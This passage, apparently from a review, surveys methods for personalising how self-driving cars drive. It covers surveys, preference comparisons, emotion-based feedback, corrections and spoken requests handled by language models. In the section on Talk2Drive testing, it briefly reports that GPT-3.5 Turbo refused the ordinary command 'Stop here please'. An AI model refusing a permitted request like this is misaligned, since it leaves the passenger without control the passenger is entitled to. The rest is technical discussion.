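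A larger survey had similar results. Insurance Journal's *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of* (2021) reports that researchers at Florida Atlantic University asked 352 people about their speed, following distance, lane changes and overtaking, then asked the same questions about a self-driving car. Most wanted the car to drive less aggressively than they did, though people who drove more aggressively wanted a more aggressive car. Men, for example, reported driving more aggressively than women and expected a slightly more aggressive car. The exception was people who trusted artificial intelligence and self-driving cars at least somewhat, who described a car that did not differ significantly from how they said they drove.

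The survey and the simulator study both support making a car usually gentler than the person's recorded driving. But the students wanted the style they believed was theirs, whereas most survey respondents wanted something milder than the style they claimed. The survey's weaknesses are that nobody in it took a ride and that its questions depend on people knowing how they drive, something the students turned out to be bad at. Trust may explain some of the difference, since a person watching a screen in a classroom has nothing to fear from the car.

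Other work supports the idea that trust matters. In *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation*, Sajednia, Akash and colleagues (2022) put people in a simulator with a system that steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. Trust played an important part in which driving style people preferred and when they took over. The traffic scenario also mattered. Basu and colleagues point to an older finding that people choose lower speeds when someone else is in control. If people want a gentler ride because they have lost control, that preference may fade as they get used to the car.

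A passenger's taste in driving may shift over the first month of owning the car, which would be a problem for the methods in this section. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person's policy stays the same throughout, and the taxi study pooled 12 weeks of trips into one set of weights. Recordings made before the car arrived would also miss the shift.

Recorded driving is still some evidence of what people want. A correlation of 0.40 is weak, but in the survey the more aggressive drivers did want the more aggressive cars. A car could reasonably use the record to set its prior, shifted towards defensive driving by an amount that depends on the manoeuvre and kept wide enough for later evidence to change it. That evidence has to come from the person as a passenger. Basu, in *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, went further and replaced demonstrations entirely by asking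 people to compare pairs of trajectories.

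## Learning from passengers' comparisons

Someone who drives badly, or not at all, can still tell which of two rides was better. Software can therefore show a person two short clips of a car in the same traffic and ask which ride they would prefer, a question researchers call a preference query. Because the question is about being driven, the answer avoids the gap that Basu and colleagues found between how people drive and how they want a car to drive. The software can also invent the traffic in the clips, which lets it ask about situations that rarely appear in recorded driving.

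The drawback of comparisons is that each answer contains little information. A recorded drive shows what a person did at every moment, whereas a choice between two clips supplies at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. Bıyık (2022) considers this an important limitation in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, and researchers have done a good deal of work on getting more information from each question.

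### How one answer changes the probabilities

To learn from an answer, the software needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the noisy-rational choice model, which the previous section applied to whole drives. With only two clips, A and B, the probability that a person with reward weights $w$ picks A is

$$P(A \mid w) = \frac{e^{\alpha R(A)}}{e^{\alpha R(A)} + e^{\alpha R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\,(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

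The probability that a person picks one clip over the other depends only on the gap between the clips' rewards. The rationality coefficient $\alpha$ again measures how reliably the person picks the better clip. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, a person picks the better clip 73% of the time when the gap is 10 points and 88% of the time when it is 20. Comparisons are also much easier to compute with than recorded drives, because the denominator has two terms instead of one for every trajectory the driver could have taken.

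The software then applies Bayes' rule to the answer, as it did to recorded drives. For example, the passenger behind the slow lorry might watch one clip of the car overtaking at once and another of it staying behind, and pick the calmer one.

| | In a hurry | Wants a calm ride |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Probability of picking the calmer clip | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Product | 0.19 | 0.26 |
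| Posterior probability | 0.42 | 0.58 |

A hurried passenger would pick the calmer clip about a quarter of the time, so this passenger could still be in a hurry. But the choice lowers the expected value of overtaking from +1 to −7.5, so a planner that maximises expected value would no longer overtake. If the passenger had picked the overtaking clip, the probability that they were in a hurry would have risen to 0.93.

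### Choosing the next question

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) developed a way for the software to compose its own questions and tested it on driving. Sadigh gives the details in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017). The simulated car shares a road with one other vehicle, and five features describe how it drives: distance from the road's edges, keeping to a lane, speed, heading, and distance from the other vehicle. The software starts with no information about the weights of these features, which it represents as a uniform distribution over a ball of radius one. Each question asks the person to choose between two clips, and corresponds to a flat cut through the centre of the ball. Weights on one side of the cut favour clip A, and weights on the other side favour clip B. The person's answer lowers the probability of the weights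 that favour the clip they rejected.

The software looks for the question that will remove the most probability even if the less helpful answer comes back. If $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ are the chances it currently gives to the two answers, it solves

$$\max_{A,B}\ \min\{\,1-P(A),\ 1-P(B)\,\}$$

The two chances add up to one, so this means finding the question whose answer is hardest to predict. Sadigh and colleagues call this volume removal. It has diminishing returns, since a question can remove more if asked early than if asked later, so the software provably loses little by choosing one question at a time. If the software asks about three times as many questions as the best possible questionnaire, it removes at least 95% as much probability. The proof does not account for errors from sampling the weights or from failing to find the best question.

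Sadigh first tested the method on simulated people with known weights and measured how closely the direction of the estimated weights matched that of the true ones. The method learned faster than both one that composed questions without trying to make them informative and one that searched a fixed set of ready-made questions. The advantage over the ready-made set disappeared when the clips no longer had to show drives a car could physically perform. Composing questions from scratch therefore helps because good pairs of physically possible manoeuvres are hard to find.

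Real people then answered ten questions each. They rated driving based on their learned weights above driving based on altered weights, but most of them had very similar learned weights, so the study did not show that the method can personalise a car. Sadigh blamed the similarity on the features and the simulator. Ten answers may also have been too few to separate people's weights, since everyone's started from the same reference distribution.

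A study that asked more questions makes that second explanation less likely. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) had ten people answer 150 questions, and their driving preferences still came out very similar. About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible steering at a fixed speed. The four features were staying in lane, speed, a straight heading and avoiding collisions, and nearly everyone wants the same thing on most of these. Such features can distinguish competent driving from incompetent driving, but telling a hurried passenger from a calm one would require features such as jerk or the gap to the car in front.

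Two of the ten differed. One preferred colliding to leaving the road, and the other mistook some collisions for near misses, which they thought acceptable for the sake of speed. A car that learned its collision weight from answers about cartoon cars on a screen would apply those opinions on real roads. This is a good reason to fix that weight in advance, as Mo and colleagues do.

Bıyık and Sadigh mainly wanted to cut the time people wait for each question. The original method took an average of 79.2 seconds to compose one driving question, which is far too long for someone sitting in front of a screen. They instead drew 500,000 pairs of trajectories in advance and had the software pick ten questions at a time, which cut the average to between 5.3 and 5.7 seconds per question. Part of the saving comes from drawing the pairs in advance, which the original method did not do.

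The difficulty with choosing ten questions at once is that the ten most informative ones tend to be nearly the same question. Bıyık and Sadigh tried four remedies of increasing complexity:

- Greedy selection ignores the problem and takes the top ten.
- Medoid selection takes the top 200, sorts them into ten clusters and uses the most central question of each.
- Boundary medoid selection does the same, but only with questions at the outer edge of the 200, which lie further apart.
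- Successive elimination repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and discards the less informative one until ten remain.

On an abstract test problem, successive elimination did best on average and greedy selection did worst. All four methods needed more questions than the slow method on that problem, because later questions in a batch cannot be based on the answers to earlier ones.

### Questions that are hard to answer

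Volume removal can choose questions that people cannot answer, as *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows with a household robot. The robot has to learn how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second splits the possibilities in half, but nobody can tell those speeds apart. The paper also proves that asking someone to compare a clip with itself is always an optimal question under volume removal, because each answer then has a probability of exactly one half, which is as unpredictable as an answer can be. The method had worked in practice only because its search usually got stuck on some other question before finding this one.

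Their alternative is to maximise the information gained about the weights:

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \sum_w P(w)\,H(\text{answer} \mid w)$$

$H$ is entropy in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. The first term measures how unsure the software is about the answer. The second measures how unsure the person would be, averaged over the weights they might have. A good question is easy for the person to answer, but the software cannot predict the answer. If two clips are about equally good under every candidate set of weights, each answer has a probability of about one half under every candidate, so Bayes' rule leaves the posterior almost unchanged.

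The three manoeuvres from the ten recorded drives behind the lorry show how the two rules differ. The passenger is again in a hurry with probability 0.7, and $\alpha$ is 0.1.

| Pair of clips | Probability removed, at least | Information gained, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Stay behind / overtake at once | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Wait, then overtake / overtake at once | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Stay behind / wait, then overtake | 0.34 | 0.04 |
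| The same clip twice | 0.50 | 0 |

Volume removal would show this passenger the same clip twice. Information gain would pick the two extreme manoeuvres, which both types of passenger have a clear opinion about. The pair in the third row does poorly because a calm passenger values those two manoeuvres equally and can only guess.

Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules on 15 people using driving and ball-throwing simulations and on 12 people with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule, mixed together. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. To encourage consistent answers, the researchers had everyone rank a plain-language list of the features beforehand. A passenger who has never thought about those features would probably answer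 less consistently.

Letting people say that two clips are about equal also helps. Bıyık and colleagues add a number $\delta$ for the smallest difference a person can notice, and "about equal" becomes more likely as the clips' rewards get closer. With $\delta$ at 1, a person would give this answer 46% of the time for two equally good clips. The answer can itself be informative. If the passenger behind the lorry says that staying behind and overtaking at once are about equal, the probability of "in a hurry" rises from 0.7 to 0.80, because the rewards of those clips differ by 10 points for a hurried passenger and 20 for a calm one.

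*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) gets more information from each comparison by also asking the passenger which feature determined their choice. If the passenger prefers the calmer clip because the other car came too close, the software learns this directly instead of having to rule out speed by elimination. The study used seven driving features and found that the software learned a person's preferences faster with this extra question than from comparisons alone.

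Bıyık and colleagues also let the software stop asking questions once the burden of the best remaining question outweighs the value of its answer. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) tunes the same trade-off for questions asked during simulated motorway driving. But whether a car should interrupt a passenger depends on what it would do with the answer.

### A head start from human drivers

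It is wasteful for a car to learn what people want from scratch when it could start from how they drive. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi et al., 2019) uses a person's demonstrations to form a rough prior about what they want, then refines it with comparisons.

*Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (Theiner, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) takes its prior from other people's driving. Its planner minimises travel time plus five weighted penalties, for speeding up, braking, cornering forces, forward jerk and sideways jerk. The paper treats the passenger's satisfaction as an unknown function of the five weights, not necessarily a weighted sum. It models this function with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions, so an answer about one setting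 also shifts the estimates for similar settings. The software then offers the pair of settings whose better member has the highest expected value. This technique, called preferential Bayesian optimisation, searches for a good ride without trying to learn everything about the passenger.

Without a prior, the technique put passengers through unpleasant test rides, and it needed an impractical number of rides once there were more than three weights to set. Theiner and colleagues therefore recorded 22 laps of a 2.4-kilometre test track by skilled drivers told to drive either comfortably or quickly. They used these laps to build a "virtual decision-maker" that rates a simulated lap by how likely a human driver would be to drive it that way. Trying five values for each of the five weights gave 3,125 settings and over 4.8 million pairs. They kept only the 243 pairs with the largest differences in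 rating, which identify the bad settings without committing the software to the one the virtual decision-maker rates highest. They also set the software to treat these ratings as much noisier than a real passenger's answers, so that the passenger's answers prevail when the two conflict.

In one simulated run, the method with the prior did as well on its first comparison as the standard method did after about 60. Each comparison takes two laps, so 60 would require about 290 kilometres of driving. Across five runs of each method, the one with the prior was consistently better, and it mostly avoided extreme speeds and taking corners needlessly slowly.

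The test favored the method. The recordings contained five driving styles. Four supplied the prior, and the simulated passenger preferred whichever ride looked most like the fifth, so this passenger wanted to be driven the way a skilled driver drives on that track. For someone who wanted a gentler ride than any of these drivers gave, the prior would be misleading, and the experiment doesn't show how many answers it would take to overcome it.

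### Reading the answers from emotions

Mo and colleagues infer which ride a passenger prefers from the passenger's average emotion score on each ride, so the passenger never has to remember and compare whole trips. But a camera that reads faces will also pick up a passenger's reaction to a phone call, and the Bayesian update would treat that reaction as a response to the driving.

The simulated car drives on a straight three-lane motorway with 18 other vehicles, on rides of up to 60 seconds. The three passengers have these emotion scores at each moment:

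- Alice's score is the car's speed.
- Bob's score is the speed, minus 2 times the forward or braking acceleration, 3 times the sideways acceleration and 4 times his motion sickness.
- Zoey's score is the speed as a fraction of 25 metres per second, as long as her sickness stays below 1 on the ten-point scale. At 1 or above, it drops to −1,000 times her sickness.

Mo and colleagues studied nine cases, varying each passenger's susceptibility to motion sickness between low, medium and high. In each case, the software learned from 256 rides and updated the weights after every eight. It used volume removal to choose which pairs of rides to compare, and skipped pairs with identical features because comparing them gives no information about the weights. The researchers tested the software on the same four additional rides before and after learning.

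| Passenger and susceptibility | Weight on speed | Weight on sickness | Weight on acceleration | Mean emotion before | Mean emotion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, low | 0.865 | 0.098 | 0.037 | 17.343 | 18.815 |
| Alice, medium | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.014 | 19.822 | 20.071 |
| Alice, high | 0.973 | 0.003 | 0.024 | 17.942 | 19.839 |
| Bob, low | 0.135 | 0.806 | 0.059 | 15.433 | 15.486 |
| Bob, medium | 0.200 | 0.648 | 0.152 | 15.846 | 15.095 |
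| Bob, high | 0.550 | 0.027 | 0.423 | 13.781 | 14.089 |
| Zoey, low | 0.874 | 0.093 | 0.032 | 0.693 | 0.761 |
| Zoey, medium | 0.823 | 0.087 | 0.090 | 0.747 | 0.756 |
| Zoey, high | 0.610 | 0.059 | 0.331 | 0.746 | −33.250 |

Mean emotion improved in seven of the nine cases, but each mean covers only four test rides. For Alice at both low and medium susceptibility, only one of the four rides improved, but by enough to raise the mean. Bob's mean fell at medium susceptibility because one ride got worse by about 4.3 points, although the other three improved. At low susceptibility, his mean rose by only 0.05 points.

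The car had no collisions with the full method. A separate safety program intervened on 1.6% of the learning steps. The car exceeded its own movement limits on 106 control steps, mostly when the planner failed to find a solution and fell back on a default command. Its sideways acceleration reached as much as 11.7 metres per second squared, against a limit of 2.2. A real passenger would react to a jolt like that, and the software would use that reaction to estimate the weights.

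### Why a weighted sum cannot express a threshold

Zoey's collapse at high susceptibility came from one of four test rides. On that ride, her sickness peaked at 1.079 and stayed at or above 1 for 7.75 seconds, which brought her mean emotion to −135.207. On the other three rides, her sickness peaked between 0.750 and 0.864, and she was fine.

Suppose Zoey compares three rides at 18, 19 and 20 metres per second, with sickness levels of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. She prefers 19 to 18, because she notices no sickness on either and 19 is faster. She also prefers 19 to 20, because 20 makes her ill. Each step up adds one metre per second and 0.2 units of sickness, so each step changes a weighted sum of speed and sickness by the same amount. Any weights that rank 19 above 18 will also rank 20 above 19, so no weights can reproduce her preferences.

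Mo and colleagues had partly prepared for this by making the sickness feature nonlinear. Its penalty stays near zero until sickness reaches 0.75, climbs steeply to 0.775 at a sickness of 1, and is almost flat beyond that. This can rank the three rides correctly, but the penalty for crossing the threshold is still finite. With the weights that the software learned for Zoey at high susceptibility, and leaving acceleration aside, the benefit of going from 16 to 20 metres per second slightly outweighs the penalty for letting her sickness rise from 0.75 to 1. But for Zoey herself, one moment above the threshold outweighs a thousand moments at top speed.

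Comparisons don't show how strongly a passenger prefers one ride to another. If one ride makes her ill and the other doesn't, her choice counts as one answer, the same as when she only slightly prefers one. When neither ride makes her ill, she chooses the faster one, and many such pairs teach the software that she likes speed.

The obvious fix is to make the threshold a constraint, so that the planner rejects any trajectory predicted to raise sickness to 1. This requires knowing where the threshold is. In the simulation, the designers put the steep part of the cost curve just below Zoey's threshold, but a real passenger's threshold would be unknown, and pinning it down from comparisons would mean making the passenger sick on some rides. It seems better to assume a low threshold and raise it cautiously.

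### Different weights, same answers

The table also shows an odd result for sickness. Bob minds it equally in all three cases, at 4 points per unit, yet the software's weight on it is 0.806 when he is hardly susceptible and 0.027 when he is highly susceptible. This is partly because the planner's features differ from the quantities in Bob's formula. For example, the planner uses squared acceleration, while his formula uses plain acceleration. Mo and colleagues also point to the link between acceleration and sickness.

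Suppose that on every ride the sickness cost $M$ is $k$ times the acceleration cost $a$. The two together then contribute

$$w_M M + w_a a = (k\,w_M + w_a)\,a$$

to the total cost, and every comparison depends only on the sum in brackets. If $k$ is 1, weights of 0.4 on sickness and 0.1 on acceleration predict exactly the same answers as 0.1 and 0.4. More comparisons of such rides would make the software surer of the sum without telling it anything about how to divide it. Demonstrations have the same weakness, but here the software could help itself by looking for pairs of rides on which the two features come apart.

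Mo and colleagues tested whether both features were needed by repeating the experiment without each one in turn. With both features, one of Zoey's twelve test rides crossed her threshold. Without the sickness feature, two did. Without the acceleration feature, none did, although rides became rougher overall. The full method produced the highest mean emotion in one of the nine cases, and each reduced version did in four. These rankings may be partly luck, since each case had only four test rides, but they don't support the idea that adding features makes passengers happier. Each added feature is also another weight to estimate from the same yes-or-no answers.

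### Preferences that change

The work described so far treats the weights as fixed, an assumption Mo and colleagues state explicitly. But a passenger may want a fast ride to the airport and a calm one home. Basu and colleagues found that how much caution people prefer also depends on the manoeuvre.

Some of this variation is predictable. If the software knows the passenger's flight time, it can add lateness as a feature and keep a single set of weights. When it can't observe the cause, it needs several sets. Bıyık describes hierarchical comparisons for this case, where the person has a different reward function for each mode of interaction with other road users. The software has to learn from the answers both what the person wants in each mode and when they switch modes, so it has much more to learn from answers that were already scarce.

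Slow change causes a different problem, because Bayes' rule as set out above gives old answers as much weight as new ones. Suppose the passenger behind the lorry picks the calmer clip ten times, then takes a new job and is in a hurry from then on. Each choice of the overtaking clip now raises the probability of "in a hurry", but because of the ten earlier answers, it takes seven such choices to push that probability past one half. If the software instead allows a 5% chance before each answer that the passenger has changed type, two choices are enough. However, the software can then never become very sure of anything. Over the same ten calm answers, the probability of "in a hurry" levels off at about 2%.

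### Corrections

A passenger who dislikes what the car is doing may not wait to be asked. They might press a button to slow it down or tell it to hold back. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, study this kind of feedback with simulated robot arms. They describe the usual method, which assumes only that the corrected trajectory is better than the original, and not that it is the best one available. A correction is then a comparison in which the person has supplied one of the two options. The software moves its estimated weights towards the features that the correction increased:

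$$\hat w_{\text{new}} = \hat w + \eta\,[\phi(\text{corrected}) - \phi(\text{original})]$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Suppose the car believes its passenger is the hurried type, with weights of 6 for a minute saved and −2 for a unit of roughness. Overtaking at once and waiting for a long gap both score 10. The car starts to overtake at once, and the passenger makes it wait. The correction gives up one minute and avoids three units of roughness, so with $\eta$ at 0.5 the weights move to 5.5 and −3.5. Waiting now scores 7.5 and overtaking at once 2.5.

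The update has also lowered the value of a minute, although the passenger may care about time as much as ever. Losey and O'Malley describe a similar case in which a robot carries coffee over a laptop and its owner pushes the arm away. The push also moves the arm away from a nearby table, so a robot using the usual method infers that the owner wants it to avoid both. A car would face this ambiguity if a passenger told it to slow down in a bend while a lorry was alongside.

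To fix this, they track how uncertain each weight is with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The filter replaces the fixed step $\eta$ with one that depends on this uncertainty, so that more certain weights move less. It also adds a little uncertainty back before every correction, because people may not know exactly what they want and their preferences may drift. This added uncertainty is the continuous counterpart of the 5% chance in the lorry example. After the corrections stop, the robot can account for the remaining uncertainty by keeping away from the table as well.

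Corrections take the car no effort to request, and passengers give them when they care. But a lack of corrections is hard to interpret. A passenger who never touches the button may be content, asleep, or unaware that the car could have driven differently.

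## Driver profiles and spoken requests

A passenger can also tell the car what they want. "I'm late for work" carries more information than a button press because it includes a reason. The car could respond by overtaking sooner, braking later or choosing another road. Since 2023, several research groups have built driving software that accepts such sentences, usually using a large language model. Other software uses a slider setting or a profile that the person fills in before the first trip. With any of these methods, the passenger avoids the dozens of comparisons that preference queries can require.

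### From a questionnaire to a way of driving

In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) adapt a vision-language-action model to individuals, using both a lasting profile of each person and requests made in the moment. The model is a neural network that takes in camera images and text and outputs driving commands.

Thirty people filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving. Each then drove the same twenty scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator, using a steering wheel and pedals. In one scenario a parked vehicle blocks the lane, and in another a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle.

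The researchers then trained two networks side by side. One turns a questionnaire into a list of numbers called a user embedding. The other turns a short stretch of driving, including the images, the car's motion and the driver's inputs, into a list of the same length. Training minimises

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(p_m,\,b)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,\text{sim}(p_j,\,b)/\tau}}$$

where $b$ comes from a stretch of driving by person $m$, $p_j$ comes from person $j$'s questionnaire, sim measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, and $\tau$ sets how much small differences count. The fraction works like a multiple-choice test. It is the probability of matching the driving to the right questionnaire, which for 25 people would be 1 in 25 by pure guessing. The formula has the same exponential form as the noisy-rational choice model, but it contains nothing about what anyone likes.

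Next, the driving network learns to use the embedding. It proposes four small adjustments to speed and steering at a time, and training favours those closest to what the person did at that moment. To keep the network from ignoring the profile, Wang and colleagues also swap in the profile of the least similar driver and rescale the recorded action by the ratio of the two drivers' averages. (The paper prints this ratio upside down, which would push the action away from the second driver's style. This is presumably a misprint.)

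The last stage teaches the network to respond to requests. Each scenario has nine sentences, covering an aggressive, a neutral and a conservative style at three levels of directness. The reward is

$$R = w_s R_{\text{safety}} + w_e R_{\text{efficiency}} + w_c R_{\text{comfort}}$$

The safety term is 1 if the time to collision stays above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Time to collision is the number of seconds left before an impact if nobody changes speed or direction. The efficiency term is highest at a preferred speed, and the comfort term is 1 while steering and acceleration stay within limits. A language model such as GPT-5 proposes the weights, thresholds and preferred speed for each sentence and scenario, within upper bounds for each style. Human experts then review these values.

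These weights exist only during training. Afterwards the network chooses an action directly from the profile and the sentence, so nobody can look up how it trades a given passenger's time against their comfort, as was possible with the planners described earlier.

### How closely the network matched its drivers

To test the profiles, Wang and colleagues sorted the drivers into clusters by their recorded driving. They then had the network drive test routes with each person's profile and counted how often its driving fell in that person's cluster. This alignment score was 0.92 for two drivers from the training data and 0.83 for two who were not in it. A baseline scored 0.42 and 0.58 for the first pair and 0.25 and 0.33 for the second.

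Each driver had only 12 routes, so a score of 0.92 means 11 routes and 0.83 means 10. The number of clusters also affects how impressive these scores are, since random guessing between two clusters would score 0.5. The baseline used less information, describing each person only by weights on speed and comfort. Still, the network had only a questionnaire for the unseen drivers, so the result suggests that a questionnaire can predict roughly how someone drives.

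Requests also had a clear effect. The benchmark's efficiency score was 18.77% higher under aggressive instructions than under conservative ones, compared with 3.70% for the original network. The share of routes completed successfully fell from 71.56% to 67.36%.

### Labels, sliders and weights

*StyleDrive* (Hao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) describes driving style more simply, labelling nearly 30,000 recorded real-world scenes as aggressive, normal or conservative. A set of rules and a vision-language model each classified every scene. A scene was labelled "aggressive" if either method classified it that way, but "conservative" only if both did, so "normal" includes some scenes on which the two disagreed. Giving these labels to an existing driving network raised its score from 79.33 to 84.10 on a measure adjusted for style.

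The labels describe a few seconds of driving rather than a person. About a third of the lane changes were labelled aggressive, but none of the driving in car parks was. Hao and colleagues do not say how a car should work out which label suits its user.

In *STAGE*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace the labels with a slider from −1 (conservative) to 1 (aggressive). They train it on pairs of driving samples, using the same formula as for passengers' comparisons, but a scoring rule determines which sample is more aggressive. The rule adds points for speed and throttle. When another vehicle is within 20 metres, it also adds points for closeness to that vehicle and for straying from the lane line. The slider therefore measures aggressiveness as the rule defines it, and users express a preference only by choosing a setting.

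Liu and colleagues prefer a slider because a phrase like "drive a bit faster" has no precise meaning. But they found that slider settings are also imprecise, because the same setting could produce full acceleration from a standstill and a slow turn at a junction, so a user might have to keep adjusting it.

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) let the user set weights for aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency. They draw random weights for each training run, so a single network learns to handle any mixture and the user can change the mixture during a trip. On one right turn, the sideways acceleration was 0.9 metres per second squared with all the weight on comfort and peaked at 4.2 with all of it on aggressiveness. The driving was still crude, with the car completing 57% of its routes on average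 in a simulation that ignored traffic lights. The baseline in the *Drive My Way* comparison was an adaptation of this method.

### Talking to a real car

*Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (2023) describes the Talk2Drive field experiments, which tested spoken requests in a real car. According to *LLM4AD* (2024), a later review, the language model wrote short programs that changed settings such as the target speed, and conventional driving software controlled the car. Takeovers by the human driver fell by at least 56.3% in every scenario and disappeared in some. Adding a memory of the person's earlier requests cut takeovers by up to 65.2% compared with the same system without memory.

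Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, later ran the Talk2Drive software on a laptop with 30 spoken commands and four language models. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused the command "Stop here please". When the speaker said the vehicle in front was weird, three models responded with a lane change and the other with a change of speed. Three of the models took between 1.8 and 3.7 seconds on average to turn speech into a command, and the other once took 105 seconds. A three-second delay hardly matters for "I'm late for work", but it matters a great deal for "stop", because a car at motorway speed covers about 90 metres in that time.

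### What "I'm late for work" might mean

*Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) distinguishes vague commands, which contain a word with no clear boundary, from ambiguous commands, which have several distinct meanings. "A bit faster" is vague, while "I'm late for work" is ambiguous, as the slow lorry example can illustrate.

Suppose the passenger says it while the car is stuck behind the lorry. They may want to arrive sooner, however rough the ride is. They may want to arrive sooner but mind rough motion as much as usual, because they are typing an apology to their manager. Or they may be talking to someone on the phone. As before, overtaking at once saves three minutes and adds four units of roughness, while waiting for a long gap saves two minutes and adds one.

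| Meaning | Probability | Value of a minute | Cost of a unit of roughness | Overtake at once | Wait, then overtake | Stay behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry, however rough | 0.50 | 10 | 2 | 22 | 18 | 0 |
| Hurry, but smoothly | 0.35 | 8 | 8 | −8 | 8 | 0 |
| Not talking to the car | 0.15 | 4 | 8 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | | | | 5.2 | 11.8 | 0 |

Software that acts on the most probable meaning overtakes at once, while software that weighs all three waits for a long gap. Waiting scores 4 points lower than overtaking at once if the first meaning is right, but 16 or 20 points higher if one of the others is.

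None of the systems described so far does this weighing. Drive My Way represents each person with a single embedding, STAGE uses one slider value, StyleDrive uses one label, and the network built by Surmann and colleagues uses one set of weights. Each is a best guess or the user's own setting, with no record of how uncertain it is. The planner would get equally definite instructions from a stranger's questionnaire and from one backed by hours of recorded driving.

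Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026) address the problem more directly in *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?*. Their system, Intent2Drive, uses a language model to infer a passenger's goal, urgency, physical or emotional condition, preferences and tolerance for risk from their words and situation. They trained it on situations described by 226 adults and on altered copies of those descriptions. But the system then reduces all this to a destination and one of three driving styles. It chose the right style in 85.4% of 240 test cases, so it was wrong in about 35, and it does not flag doubtful cases for the planner.

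Existing systems could readily supply the missing probabilities. A language model computes a probability for each possible answer before it gives one. The matching test in *Drive My Way* could produce a probability for each profile from a few seconds of driving. The network built by Surmann and colleagues accepts any mixture of weights, including a posterior mean. Connecting these parts would still require checking that the probabilities are accurate, since a language model can assign a high probability to a wrong interpretation of what a passenger meant.

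### Checking what the passenger meant

A car could instead ask passengers to confirm what they want. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) describes a simulated taxi that restates every request as "drive faster", "drive more carefully" or "stop" and asks whether that is correct before acting. It interpreted 32 of 33 test requests correctly. The one it got wrong was a request to stop, which it took as a request for a more comfortable ride. A confirmation question lets the passenger catch such a mistake, but someone who urgently wants to stop must first answer it.

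The question also offers only one interpretation. If the taxi asked the late passenger "You want me to drive faster, is this correct?", they would say yes whether they meant the first or the second meaning in the table. It would be more useful to ask whether they mind a rougher ride.

Language models have become fairly good at noticing that a command is incomplete. *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 202 written scenarios involving commands to a vehicle, such as unlocking the doors or turning off lane assistance. In 20 scenarios, the correct response was to ask for clarification. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, failed to ask in 14 of these, GPT-4o in five and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in one. Gemini also carried out 40 of the 41 commands that needed no clarification, so it was not simply asking every time.

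These results may not carry over to driving style. The benchmark supplies a perfect transcript, and its clarification category covers commands that are ambiguous or lack information needed to act safely. "I'm late for work" doesn't obviously lack anything, because a model can interpret it as "drive faster" without identifying other possible meanings.

A moving car can't wait for an answer as easily as most robots can. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) describes a robot that stops moving while it asks what an instruction means. A car on a motorway can't do that, so it needs an acceptable default, such as staying behind the lorry ahead until the passenger replies.

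### Is a familiar style a welcome one?

*Drive My Way* rewards the network for driving as the person did, and its alignment score measures whether the result resembles that person's driving. Ten evaluators also compared recordings of the drivers with the network's imitations, and their average similarity ratings for the four main drivers ranged from 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10. None of these measures shows whether the drivers would enjoy the ride as passengers. Basu and colleagues found that people tend to prefer a calmer style than their own, so they might enjoy an accurate imitation less than a calmer ride.

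Liu and colleagues argue for familiar driving because people trust a car less, and take over more often, when it drives very differently from a human. This concern is reasonable for someone who has to supervise the car and predict what it will do next, but it is less relevant to a passenger in the back seat. It also supports driving like a human in general more than copying a particular person's style.

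In another test in *Drive My Way*, five evaluators watched clips of three systems driving in four types of scenario and scored them on how well they followed the requested style, on comfort and efficiency, and on how safe they seemed. Whichever system was driving, two evaluators always gave their highest scores to the conservative clips, two to the aggressive clips, and one to the neutral clips. Their own tastes probably influenced the scores. This is a problem for a test of whether a car follows instructions, but it gives a hint of what people like. A car needs that kind of information about its passengers, and matching recorded driving doesn't provide it.

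The takeover counts in the Talk2Drive experiments are better evidence than similarity because they record decisions made by people in the moving car. They are still incomplete evidence, since people also take over for safety reasons and may put up with a ride they dislike. The thirty drivers in *Drive My Way* could have given more direct evidence by rating rides blind, as the students in Basu and colleagues' study did.

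### Should a request loosen the safety margin?

When a passenger asks for an aggressive style, Drive My Way's training reward allows a shorter time to collision and puts more weight on efficiency. In the emergency-braking test, the aggressive style lowered the driving score, which combines progress with penalties for collisions and other infractions, for all four main drivers. One driver's score fell from 95.10 to 84.02 as the average speed rose from 8.06 to 9.58 metres per second. The other three lost between 0.9 and 2 points. The test had only three routes, so a single bad run could explain the large drop.

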